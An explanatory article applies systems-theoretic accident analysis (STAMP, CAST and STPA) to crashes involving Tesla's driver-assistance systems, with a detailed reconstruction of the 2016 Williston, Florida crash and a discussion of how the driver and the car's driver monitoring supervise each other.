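# Systems-theoretic analyses of Tesla Autopilot and robotaxi crashes

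## Accidents as failures of control: the method and the vehicles

Systems-theoretic accident analysis treats accidents in complex systems as failures of control across the whole system. For a car crash, that system includes the vehicle and its software, the driver, the company that built the car and the regulator that oversees the company. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the underlying theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and presented it at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Analysts use two procedures based on STAMP, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) for accidents that have happened and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for finding hazards beforehand.

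Engineers have applied these procedures to aircraft, ships, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and hospitals, and more recently to cars that do some or all of their own driving. Since 2016, drivers have died in crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance system switched on, and in October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In both kinds of crash, a machine was steering and a person or a company had the job of supervising it, so it is not obvious where an explanation of the causes should stop.

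Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents come from parts that break or people who err. The usual remedies are therefore duplicate parts, generous safety margins and detailed procedures for operators. Leveson keeps all of this but thinks it is incomplete, because engineering has changed since the 1970s. Computers now control nearly everything, and software does not wear out. When it contributes to a loss, it is usually doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. People who once operated machinery directly now mostly supervise its automation, a task much harder to reduce to a procedure. The paper is about chemical plants, but its account of software and human supervision also fits a Tesla on the motorway fairly well.

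### One control loop

A driver on a motorway in a car that automatically keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead must still watch the road and the system, and take over when necessary. In STAMP, the driver is a *controller*, meaning a person, machine or organisation that directs the behaviour of something else. The driver's *control actions* are switching the system on or off, setting a speed, braking and steering. The driver gets *feedback* through the windscreen, the dashboard display, the warning chimes and the feel of the wheel, and uses it to build a *process model*. This is a set of beliefs about the car and the road, such as that the system is on, that it has detected the lorry ahead and that it will slow down in time. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), a tutorial from MIT, adds the *control algorithm*, the rule or habit the controller uses to choose an action based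 on those beliefs.

The loop's purpose is to make the car meet certain conditions. In an automotive example, Thomas starts with the losses to prevent, including death and serious injury, and works back to hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. One such hazard is that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects. The corresponding *safety constraint* is that the vehicle must keep that distance. Separating hazards from losses lets engineers focus on what they can control, such as how fast the car passes a row of parked vehicles and how much room it leaves, rather than on whether a child runs into the road. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) sorted 100 incidents from a public database of harms and near misses involving AI and found that failure to keep a minimum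 separation was the common cause of the injuries and property damage.

The driving software is also a controller, in a second loop below the driver. It commands the brakes, motor and steering, and takes its feedback from cameras or radar. Its process model is a set of variable values, such as those recording that an object ahead is 60 metres away and moving. The driver therefore controls a controller, and knows its state largely through what the designers chose to display. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, a study of a 2014 explosion at a Dutch chemical plant, Leveson observes that accidents often happen when a process model no longer matches the real state of things. Trouble also arises when people working on the same task have different ideas of what the system is doing or what to do about it. A car that steers itself under supervision is prone to a similar mismatch, because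 the driver may count on the software to brake for an obstacle when the designers assumed the driver would.

A command that leads to a hazard is an *unsafe control action*, and Leveson distinguishes four kinds. With braking as the command, they might look like this:

- The software brakes hard on an empty stretch of motorway with a lorry close behind.
- Neither the software nor the driver brakes, though a stopped vehicle is blocking the lane.
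- The driver brakes for the stopped vehicle, but too late.
- The software starts braking in time and lets go before the car has slowed enough.

The same four kinds apply to companies and regulators. A recall that arrives two years late is a mistimed control action.

### When nothing breaks

Suppose the car in this example is following a van at 110 km/h. The van changes lane, and a broken-down car is standing in the space ahead. The software receives a radar echo from the broken-down car, but its designers wrote it to disregard stationary echoes at high speed, because bridges and road signs produce them all the time and braking for them would endanger whoever is behind. The driver has one hand on the wheel, which the sensor in the steering column detects, so no warning sounds. The driver is looking at the map on the screen. After months in which the car has slowed for traffic by itself, looking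 away feels like a small risk. The car hits the stationary vehicle at speed.

The case is invented, but designers of cruise control have long had to make that trade-off with radar. No part of the car broke. The radar detected the obstacle, the software met its specification, and the steering sensor measured what it was designed to measure. In the 2018 *STPA Handbook*, Leveson counts unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed as a cause of accidents, alongside component failure. In her 2026 paper, she argues that most software-related losses stem from the software's requirements, because developers made a wrong or incomplete assumption about how the system would operate or left some condition unhandled. Every part of the invented car would pass a test against its specification, but no specification made anyone or anything responsible for a stationary car that appears suddenly in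 front of a driver who is looking elsewhere.

A conventional account would describe the crash as a chain of events in which the van moved over, the driver did not brake, and the car struck the obstacle. An investigator who traces this chain back in search of a root cause tends to stop at the driver. In the Moerdijk study, Leveson borrows an explanation from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that it is difficult to continue backtracking "through" a human being. A driver's inattention already seems to explain the crash, whereas a broken bolt would lead someone to ask about the steel.

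The remedy for "driver error" is to tell drivers to pay attention. That leaves in place the radar rule and a sensor that cannot distinguish a driver watching the road from one merely resting a hand on the wheel. The next owner can still learn to look away over months of smooth driving. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares the result to whack-a-mole, in which an organisation fixes symptoms and keeps having the same accident.

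Leveson separates three levels of cause. The lowest is what happened, in this case the impact. The middle level is the conditions that produced it, such as the radar rule and the glance at the map. The top level is the reasons those conditions existed. Her examples include overconfidence, poor learning from incidents, pressure to produce and weak management of design changes. She expects the largest gains from removing top-level causes because they affect a whole company or industry, while the events at the lowest level are usually specific to one accident.

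In the Moerdijk study, Leveson says that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. No accident could count against that claim, so it is better read as a decision about where to look. The decision is worth making only if it leads to causes that other investigators miss and that somebody can fix. Some evidence suggests that it does. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (2021), by Thomas, Birla and colleagues, reports on sessions in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission invited more than 60 of its staff to try CAST. Small groups analysed two real events and then compared their results with the official investigations. The participants noted that most of what they had found was missing from the official results, including the reasons for unsafe human behaviour and some mistaken engineering assumptions.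 This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because an expert in the method led the sessions, no other groups tried a rival method on the same events, and finding an additional cause does not show that it contributed to the event.

### The steps of CAST

The standard guide is Leveson's *CAST Handbook* of 2019. A software developer's summary of it, joelparkerhenderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, divides the work into five steps:

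1. **Assemble the basic facts.** The analyst draws a boundary round the system, names the loss, the hazard and the constraints that would have prevented the hazard, and sets down the events without verdicts. This step also covers the physical equipment and its safeguards, and it ends in a list of questions.
2. **Model the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controlled what, with commands going down and information coming back up.
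3. **Analyse each controller.** The analyst works out what part each one played in the loss and why it behaved as it did.
4. **Look for flaws across the structure.** These are the matters that belong to no single controller: communication and coordination, the handling of safety information, culture, money, and change over time.
5. **Make recommendations.** Each one needs somebody responsible for carrying it out and some means of finding out whether it worked.

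For a car crash, the second step produces a diagram with many levels, and the driver and vehicle occupy only the bottom. Leveson draws the typical structure for a regulated industry as two hierarchies side by side, one for developing the product and one for operating it. Each level sets policies or standards for the level below and receives reports from it. Information must also pass between the two hierarchies. A manufacturer must tell users what its safety analysis assumed about the conditions of use, and it must learn from experience with the product in use. A car company does the first through manuals, warnings and software limits, and the second through crash reports and vehicle data. "Control" here includes orders, procedures, shared values, unwritten habits and anything else that shapes what people at lower levels do.

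In the third step, the analyst starts with the controller nearest the physical process and moves upward. For each controller, the analyst records its responsibilities for preventing the loss and its unsafe control actions, then looks for the reasons for those actions in flawed process models and in context. Leveson assumes that, with few exceptions, people don't deliberately do what they expect to cause an accident. An act that looks foolish afterwards probably made sense given what the person knew, their competing goals and the demands on their attention, so the analyst asks why it seemed right at the time. Phrases such as "should have" and "could have" in a draft are a sign of hindsight bias.

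For the driver in the invented crash, the answer includes months of faultless braking and the absence of a warning. The engineer who wrote the radar rule may have had many complaints about cars that braked for no reason. A manager may have seen figures on miles driven but none on how often drivers looked away. These reasons help explain what people did, but they don't clear anyone of blame. Leveson leaves blame to the courts because, she argues, it makes people hide information and does nothing to change the conditions in which they acted. The analyst starts by assuming good faith, but documents may show that managers knew of a danger and carried on. The analyst then still has to explain what made carrying on attractive.

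Walsh and Schulker work through all five steps on a case from medicine. A health system used a machine-learning model to pick patients for a programme of extra care. The Black patients in the programme were considerably sicker than the white ones, which suggested that the model was scoring Black patients' risk too low. It predicted future insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need, but some groups use less care than they need. Walsh and Schulker examined the control structure and noted that the engineers had no better measure of need, the administrators had approved a model whose workings they could not see, and the doctors trusted it. None of these groups received feedback on the results of the model's decisions, so one recommendation was to collect and publish them. Walsh and Schulker also warn that a human in the loop does not remove the risk, since people may trust an algorithm too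 much. Any car whose safety depends on a supervising driver has the same weakness.

A CAST analysis is limited by the available facts. Leveson based the Moerdijk analysis on the Dutch Safety Board's published report, and could not obtain much of the missing information once the investigation was over. Where information was missing, she wrote down the question that an investigator using CAST would have asked. Outside analysts who apply CAST to a Tesla or Cruise crash are in much the same position. Investigators did not write their reports to fill in a control structure, and a report can cover the vehicle and the driver thoroughly but contain little about why an engineer or an executive made a particular choice. An analyst may infer these reasons, provided that the reader can tell the inferences from the investigators' findings.

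### How STPA differs

STPA applies the same theory before an accident happens. Thomas gives it four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them. The controller may give an unsafe command, perhaps because of a faulty sensor reading, or it may give the right command but the command never reaches the brakes or the brakes do not respond. The analyst then turns each scenario into requirements, such as a time limit for the software's response.

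CAST examines the one scenario that occurred, while STPA is meant to identify all the scenarios that could occur, though nobody can show that its list is complete. A blind comparison from 2022, summarised in MIT's catalogue of STAMP research, gives STPA some support. Separate teams applied STPA and HAZOP, the process industry's standard hazard study, to a system with real flaws that neither team knew about. STPA produced critical recommendations that HAZOP had missed and that would have prevented the actual accidents. Thomas, who teaches STPA, co-wrote the study, so it should be replicated by outsiders.

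The two procedures can be compared after a crash. If the manufacturer carried out an STPA, it should include the scenario that occurred. joelparkerhenderson lists three possible reasons the crash still happened: the analysts missed the scenario, they found it but nobody put an effective control in place, or the system and its surroundings changed afterwards. The last is especially relevant to cars that receive over-the-air updates, which are new software sent wirelessly to vehicles already in use.

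### The vehicles

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation and most people call driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. At Level 4, the system does all the driving without human supervision, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. When it cannot or should not continue, it must bring the vehicle to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition. The levels indicate who is responsible for watching the road, not how well the system drives. A car that drives for hours without a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker leaves the supervision to the driver.

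| Name | Company | Level | Use and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 2 | Keeps the car in its lane and matches the speed of traffic; the driver supervises. Tesla introduced its automatic steering in 2015. |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla | 2 | Also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights; the driver supervises. Tesla added the word in brackets in 2024. |
| Robotaxi | Tesla | Level 4 is the aim | Taxi service that opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat. |
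| Cruise | General Motors | 4 | Driverless taxis, best known from San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. |
| Waymo | Alphabet | 4 | Driverless taxis, open to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020 and later in other US cities. |

The automation level determines the lower part of the control structure. In a Level 2 car, the driver's loop sits above the software's loop. A Level 4 car has no driver's loop, so the driver's duties fall to the software and the company, including the remote assistance staff who advise or instruct the car from a control room. Product names don't reliably indicate which structure applies. Full Self-Driving, despite its name, needs a driver. A Robotaxi with an employee on board has a controller that an empty one lacks, so an analyst of a Robotaxi crash first needs to establish who was in the car and what that person could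 do. The name "Autopilot" covers several generations of sensors, computers and driver monitoring (which estimates whether the driver is paying attention), so a finding about a car from 2016 may not hold for a later one.

### What analysts have published

Very few CAST analyses of crashes involving these vehicles have been published. The clear example is Stephanie Alvarez's 2017 doctoral thesis at Mines ParisTech, which applies an extended CAST to a Tesla crash. The accidents and incidents in the CAST titles in MIT's catalogue involve airliners, ships, an oil rig, the Fukushima nuclear plant and hospital laboratory data, and Alvarez's thesis stands out among them for combining automated driving with crash analysis. The catalogue leans towards work by MIT's own students and collaborators, and other analyses may well exist in conference proceedings or company files, but no CAST of the Cruise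 dragging or of a Waymo crash has become a standard reference. A thesis is also largely one person's work, whereas Thomas and colleagues got the most consistent results from teams of about four or more.

The related literature is larger. Engineers have carried out STPA studies of driver assistance, including automated parking and cruise control, but these look for hazards in advance and do not explain any particular crash. Researchers have also built a STAMP model of a road transport system, which covers the organisations above the driver. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has written analyses of the Cruise dragging that do not use STAMP. Official investigators did not use it either for the Tesla crashes or for the best-known earlier case, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Their reports contain most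 of the evidence now available for building a control structure for these crashes.

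## Setting up an analysis: the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. An oncoming truck turned left across its path, towards a side road. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, and the impact sheared off its roof. Joshua Brown, who was 40 and alone in the car, died. The truck driver was unhurt.

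The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not compel them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can also investigate defects and oversee recalls, published a second official record, *Special Crash Investigations* (2018). The hazards, constraints and control structure below come from applying the first two steps of CAST to the agencies' findings, and neither agency drew them up.

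### The events

In their medical case, Walsh and Schulker first listed the events in a numbered table headed "What happened?" and then added explanations. The NTSB's data are enough to make a similar table for the Williston crash.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 41 min | The car sets off from Cedar Key. |
| 6.4 min | The car slows almost to a stop, and the driver takes manual control. |
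| 6.2 min | The driver switches automatic steering back on. |
| 1 min 51 s | The driver sets the cruising speed to 74 mph (119 km/h). This is the last recorded input. |
| 1 min 35 s | From here on, the software detects no vehicle ahead. |
| About 9.7 s | The load on the motor starts to fall as the car goes downhill. |
| Unknown | The truck begins its left turn. |
| 0 | The car hits the trailer at 74 mph. Neither the driver nor the software has braked or steered away. |
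| 8.4 s after | The car hits a utility pole, and its airbags deploy. |

The speed limit was 65 mph. At 74 mph, the car covered about 2.3 miles between the driver's last input and the trailer.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute drive. During those 37 minutes, the sensor in the steering column detected the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The longest stretch between alerts without hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes. Seven times, the dashboard displayed a warning to hold the wheel, and a chime followed six of those warnings. These figures are only indirect evidence of where he was looking.

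The car had a camera and a radar. Tesla designed the collision warning and emergency braking to respond to slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera detected something in the car's path that the software could not classify as a vehicle, the car would brake for it only if the radar detected it too. The log contains no sign that the software detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or a stationary object.

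This limit was common in the industry. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed reported designing its emergency braking to brake for crossing traffic in vehicles up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 both failed to respond effectively to vehicles crossing their path. Investigators found no mechanical fault that would have affected the Tesla's steering or stopping. As in the invented motorway crash earlier, every part seems to have worked as its designers intended.

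### How far to trust the record

The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. Highway plans put the crest of a hill 1,132 feet (345 m) west of the junction, and a car doing 74 mph covers that distance in 10.4 seconds. A witness travelling behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn, so for some of those seconds the truck was still in the opposite turning lane and not yet in the Tesla's way.

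Ergin (2022) reports in *One of the First Fatalities of a Self-Driving Car* that NHTSA's crash team arrived at a shorter time, about 7.25 seconds. Much of the difference probably comes from the hill, because the team placed the visible crest only 740 feet (225 m) from the junction. The car's log fits the longer distance somewhat better. The load on the motor started to fall about 9.7 seconds before impact, so the descent began roughly 1,050 feet out. The log doesn't quite settle which distance is right, since a driver may not see over a hill at the exact point where the slope begins.

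Either figure is good enough for most purposes. A car at 74 mph needs about 130 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and then hard braking. Without braking, it covers that distance in four seconds. Slowing down might have been enough to avoid the crash, because the car struck the truck about 45 feet behind the truck's front bumper and only 26 feet of trailer still had to pass. How early the truck's turn became obvious matters more, and neither estimate shows that.

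Another problem is that most of the evidence about how the car behaved came through Tesla. The car's log covered 53 variables over the 42 hours before the crash, far more than most crash investigators get. However, the car had no standard event data recorder, and nobody sold a tool that could read its memory, so the NTSB relied on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the data. The part of the NHTSA crash team's report that Ergin reproduces explains that a Tesla representative had taken the logs out of the car before the team heard about the crash, and that the team later worked from a translated copy. This doesn't make the evidence wrong, but an analyst should compare it with evidence that didn't come from the company, such as the damage, the witness and the road plans. The agreement between the motor's load and the hill is a small check of this kind.

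Some gaps remain, and it is better to write them down as questions than to fill them with the likeliest answer:

- **When did the truck start to turn, and did it stop first?** The truck driver refused to be interviewed. The truck moved again the day after the crash, which made some of its engine data on the crash unavailable.
- **What did the car's camera record?** The images that investigators recovered had nothing to do with the crash.
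- **What was Brown doing?** Investigators found no evidence that he was using a device, but his phone and one laptop were too badly damaged for a firm answer. The NTSB concluded that he was not attending to the road and could not determine why.
- **Was the truck driver impaired?** A blood test showed that he had used marijuana. The NTSB could not tell whether it affected him at the time.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets Tesla's first statement about the crash beside the NTSB's findings. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". The sun was high and behind the car, and the witness did not remember any glare. Without images from the camera, the analysis should treat the bright sky as Tesla's hypothesis, which has much less support than the design limit on crossing traffic.

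The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cautions against drawing general conclusions about a vehicle's safety systems from a single crash, because each crash is a unique sequence of events. Although one crash can't show how often Autopilot fails, it can show that the system let a driver do something dangerous that other owners could also do, which is the kind of conclusion a CAST analyst looks for.

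### Losses, hazards and constraints

The losses were a man's death and damage to two vehicles, some fences and a utility pole. The hazard is better described as a state of the whole system, such as the one in Thomas's automotive example, a failure to keep a safe distance. "Autopilot did not detect the truck", "the driver was not watching" and "the truck did not give way" are all true or close to it, but each singles out one controller and so decides the result of the analysis in advance.

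Walsh and Schulker's coding of AI incidents somewhat supports this choice, because lost separation was a common cause of physical harm. Their 100 cases involved seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Injuries and property damage came mainly from AI systems that move, and losses of freedom, income or benefits mainly from software that supports decisions in courts, social services and workplaces. The common hazards in those settings were imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit.

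They concluded that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions that lead to them may be. On this view, the Williston crash involved the same hazard as any collision between two cars, and the analyst needs to explain how control was lost. An incident database holds what people chose to report, so the counts from coding it cannot show how common a hazard is on the road. The counts also do not show that starting from this hazard leads an analyst to better recommendations.

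Such a broad hazard fits nearly every collision, so it becomes useful only when the analyst turns it into constraints specific enough to compare with the evidence. The first constraint below reverses the hazard, and the others state what is needed to meet the first.

| Safety constraint | At Williston |
|---|---|
| The car must keep a minimum safe distance from vehicles, people and objects. | The car hit the trailer at full speed. |
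| If the gap is closing, the driver or the software must notice and act while there is still room. | Neither reacted. |
| For every kind of obstacle the road can produce, the driver or the software must have the job of responding, and the driver must know which. | Crossing traffic was the driver's job. The NTSB concluded that his use of Autopilot indicated a poor understanding of its limits. |
| If the driver stops supervising, the car must detect it and respond quickly. | The driver could go nearly six minutes without touching the wheel. |
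| The software must operate only on roads that suit its design. | The driver could switch it on wherever the lane markings were clear enough. |

The third row is the least obvious and probably the most useful. The software was not designed to detect a truck crossing the road, so only the driver could have been watching for one. Tesla's statement described both the driver and the software as failing to notice the truck, as if both had been watching.

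### Where to draw the boundary

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. If the analyst draws the system boundary around Tesla, its customers and its regulator, the analysis leaves out the truck driver's failure to give way.

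Including the truck driver adds another set of organisations to the analysis. He was the owner and only driver of a one-truck company called Okemah Express. Roadside inspectors had found working-hours violations in 11 of his 18 inspections, and the company had no records of a drug-testing programme. The federal trucking regulator sent the company a warning letter in 2011 and did not review the company after the crash. In control terms, the manager and the driver were the same person, so the company had no one else to notice when the driver broke a rule. An analyst interested in trucking could write a separate CAST on this problem.

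A study of driver assistance can make a reasonable compromise by keeping the truck driver in the diagram and leaving out the organisations behind him. A car that shares the road with trucks has to cope with drivers who fail to give way, whoever employs them. The truck driver also had to judge what the Tesla would do. The witness who watched the car approach thought its driver would need to slow down, and the truck driver may have thought the same. With this boundary, the analysis can't produce a recommendation about trucking firms, and the analyst should say so at the start.

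The trailer is another borderline case. It had no side guards to stop a car from sliding underneath, and the United States had no standard for them. The NTSB thought guards were unlikely to have made much difference, since crash tests of guards typically run at 35 mph and this car was traveling at 74 mph. It had about four and a half times as much energy as it would have had at 35 mph. Leaving out trailer design therefore matters little for Williston, but in a slower crash of the same type it could mean missing a life-saving recommendation.

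### Who controlled what

The second step is the control structure. The table gives each line within the chosen boundary, starting at the road and working up.

| Controller and what it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Software controls car | Steering, braking, motor power | Camera, radar, speed, steering angle |
| Driver controls car | Brake, accelerator, steering wheel | View of the road, movement of the car |
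| Driver controls software | On and off, cruising speed | Dashboard icons, written warnings, chimes |
| Software controls driver | Instructions to hold the wheel, and a full stop if the driver ignores them all | Force on the steering wheel, seat-belt latch |
| Tesla controls software | Design rules, speed caps, over-the-air updates | Logs that cars upload from time to time |
| Tesla controls driver | Owner's manual, on-screen cautions | The same logs, if somebody examines them for this purpose |
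| NHTSA controls Tesla | Vehicle standards, guidance, defect investigations, recalls | Crash reports, answers to its questions, its own tests |
| Florida's transport department controls both drivers | Speed limit, signs, markings, layout of the junction | Crash records, traffic counts, speed surveys |
| Truck driver controls truck | Steering, accelerator, brakes | View of the highway, including the oncoming car |

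The driver and the software control each other, because the software also checks for hands on the wheel and can stop the car if it detects none. On Brown's last trip, the warnings never reached the second chime. He could end them by applying a small force to the wheel, then take his hands off again.

Tesla controlled how owners used Autopilot partly through software and partly through written instructions, which the NTSB called hard and soft constraints. For example, one hard constraint kept Autopilot from starting unless the driver's seat belt was fastened, and another limited the car to 45 mph when Autopilot could not detect the speed limit. Autopilot allowed 5 mph over the limit on an undivided road earlier in the trip, but it would have allowed up to 90 mph on US-27A, which Tesla's system classified as a "preferred" road.

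The soft constraints were in the owner's manual, where Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads (those that traffic joins and leaves by ramps) and to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and four cautions. The NTSB concluded that Brown either did not know of this guidance or did not follow it.

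A printed warning is a command that gives Tesla no feedback on whether an owner has read it, let alone obeyed it. The logs could have provided some of that feedback, since they recorded how often drivers touched the wheel, but they may have been less useful for showing where people drove. Tesla could not give the NTSB data on the car's route, so investigators had to work it out from the starting point, speeds and turns. If route data was normally missing, Tesla had no easy way to see how many owners were using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic. An analyst with access to Tesla would want to know who looked at the logs before May 2016 and what they were looking for.

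Higher in the diagram, NHTSA's commands to Tesla were rather weak at the time. Manufacturers test new technology themselves and decide when to sell it, and NHTSA may write a standard once the technology has matured. NHTSA published its first federal policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, four months after the crash. The policy was voluntary and dealt mainly with systems more automated than Autopilot. NHTSA also investigated Autopilot and the emergency braking for defects, and closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding one. The NTSB has no command line in the diagram because it can only make recommendations, such as urging manufacturers to limit driver assistance to the conditions they had designed it for.

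An analysis could easily overlook Florida's transport department because its part of the structure appears to have worked. In five years there had been seven non-fatal crashes near the junction, including three at the junction itself. The junction met none of the five applicable tests for installing traffic lights. The truck driver could see 1,132 feet down the road, more than the 842 feet that the guidelines recommend for a truck turning across a 70 mph road.

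A junction without traffic lights depends on drivers watching for one another. Some of the cars approaching this junction could now steer themselves but could not detect a truck crossing in front of them. A careful analyst would look for a line of communication through which Tesla or NHTSA told road authorities this. There should also be a line in the other direction, because the state knew exactly which highways had side roads and driveways, while Tesla took its road types from a commercial map in which a highway with both could still count as preferred. Without evidence of these lines, the analyst marks them as missing in the diagram.

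### Alvarez's extended version of CAST

Alvarez analysed the Williston crash in her thesis, *Safety Benefit Assessment, Vehicle Trial Safety and Crash Analysis of Automated Driving* (2017). Her method, CASCAD, combines CAST with elements of existing crash-analysis methods and with new guidance for crashes involving automated driving.

By her own account, Alvarez was motivated more by doubts about road-safety research than by doubts about CAST. She argues that the field's usual framework may not suit the new interactions that automation creates at every level of road transport, from the vehicle to the institutions above it. The thesis applies STAMP to this problem in three places: an STPA that generates questions for judging whether a motorway-driving system would improve safety, a pair of STPAs used to build a framework for running road trials safely, and, last, crash analysis.

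It makes sense to add road-crash methods to CAST, which is a general procedure that can also be used for chemical plants and has no specific steps for measuring sight lines or reconstructing speeds. At Williston, such measurements and reconstructions produced the most useful numbers about the last ten seconds before the crash. Road-crash researchers also tend to separate the driving task that failed, such as noticing the truck, from the condition behind the failure, such as low alertness. This distinction helps when the driver is dead and the analyst has to infer what he believed.

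Working from the information then available, Alvarez concluded only that a STAMP-based approach had potential as a framework for automated driving. The NTSB didn't adopt its report until September of the year she submitted her thesis, so she may have had less evidence than an analyst would have today. Her one example shows that the method's inventor can use it. To find out whether its additions improve on ordinary CAST, separate teams would have to analyse the same crash with each method and compare their findings.

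### The same crash by other methods

Ergin, a psychologist at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, analysed Williston with the "five whys", in which the analyst keeps asking why until a root cause appears. The crash occurred because the Tesla driver did not try to avoid the truck. He did not try because he did not see it, and he did not see it because he was distracted. He was distracted because the automation left him too little to do and he relied on it too much. He relied on it too much because he did not know enough about its limits. Ergin therefore recommends that manufacturers and governments do more to inform drivers.

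Each step is plausible, but the method allows only one answer per question. The first answer excludes the truck driver from the rest of the analysis. The last question, why Brown relied on Autopilot, could equally be answered by saying that it let him go for minutes without touching the wheel, or that it was available on a road that did not suit it. Those answers would lead to changes in the car, while Ergin's leads to more information for drivers, even though Brown already had a manual with 16 warnings.

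Ergin also carried out a barrier analysis, which lists the safeguards that might have prevented the crash and records whether each one worked. Ergin lists seven, including the speed limit, the hands-off warning, the collision warning and the automatic brakes, and counts them all as having failed. "Failed" is misleading for the collision warning and the brakes, since Tesla had not designed either for crossing traffic. The whole industry lacked systems that could handle crossing traffic, so they had to be invented rather than repaired. Ergin acknowledges that another researcher might have chosen different barriers.

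Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driver error or designer error*, focus more on why Brown's behaviour might have made sense to him. They use the perceptual cycle model, a psychological theory in which people's expectations direct what they look for, and what they find then changes their expectations. They draw one diagram of what was supposed to happen and another of what they think did happen, with Autopilot as a second agent with its own picture of the road. In the first, the driver sees the truck, notices that neither the display nor the car is responding to it, and takes over. In the second, he has had about nine months of good experience with the system and no longer feels the need to check. They argue that a system that works 99.9% of the time gives its users a false idea of what it can do, and that "designer error" describes the crash better than "driver error".

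This is much closer to CAST, and it explains something that the five whys leave out, but it is an inference about a man nobody could interview. Banks and colleagues base it on the investigators' data and on public evidence, including YouTube, that he had been testing what the system could do. That evidence could also mean that he knew the system's limits quite well and took the risk anyway.

Blaming "designer error" also ends the analysis too early, one level above the driver. Tesla's engineers had their own reasons for what they built, and no manufacturer's emergency braking handled crossing traffic at the time. A CAST analyst would treat the designers as the psychologists treated Brown, asking what they knew and why the design seemed acceptable to them. The perceptual-cycle account is a good first hypothesis about Brown's process model. Testing it would require evidence of what he had learned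 to expect from the car and how the car responded when he stopped paying attention.

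## Analysing the driver and the driver monitoring

A Level 2 car needs two control loops, one in which the driver supervises the driving software and one in which the software supervises the driver, because its designers rely on the driver to catch the software's mistakes and on the software to detect when the driver has stopped watching for them. What Brown had learned to expect from his car concerns the first loop, and how the car responded when he stopped paying attention concerns the second.

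| | Driver supervises software | Software supervises driver |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Steer, brake, switch the system off | Written warning, chime, slowing down, refusing to switch on again |
| Feedback | The road, the display, the movement of the car | Turning force on the wheel and, in some cars, a camera facing the driver |
| Process model | Whether the system is on, what it has detected, what it will do next | Whether the driver is ready to take over |
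| Typical flaw | The driver expects the car to react to something it has not detected | The software treats a driver who is looking at a phone as attentive |

Until the car starts to brake, its behaviour gives the driver no feedback about whether it has detected a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead. If the car has missed the vehicle, the driver finds out only when the expected braking doesn't come, which leaves less time to react. At 70 mph (113 km/h), the car travels 31 metres for each second the driver waits to see what it will do. The display may show which vehicles the software has detected, but the driver can't watch the road while reading it.

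Ergonomists have described the same pair of loops without using STAMP. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, in which Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors critiques an NTSB crash report, includes a flow diagram where the driver monitors the system and the system monitors the driver. The Institute argues that if the car cannot confirm that the driver is watching for hazards, the system is incomplete and should not operate. It also cites studies finding that supervising a partly automated car takes more mental effort than driving an ordinary one, and that people can drive worse for up to 40 seconds after taking over.

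Taken literally, the Institute's rule would ban every Level 2 car, because no sensor can determine with certainty what a driver is paying attention to. A more workable rule would limit how long a driver can look away before the car detects it. The choice of sensor would then matter a lot.

### What steering torque measures

Autopilot has long inferred attention from steering torque, the twisting force that a hand puts on the wheel, which is a poor measure of attention. A driver who watches the road with one hand resting lightly on the rim may apply too little torque to register and get a needless warning. One who looks elsewhere with a hand on the wheel, like the driver in the invented motorway crash, may get no warning. Some other manufacturers use capacitive sensors, which detect a hand's touch without any twisting. These prevent many needless warnings but cannot detect whether the driver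 is looking at the road.

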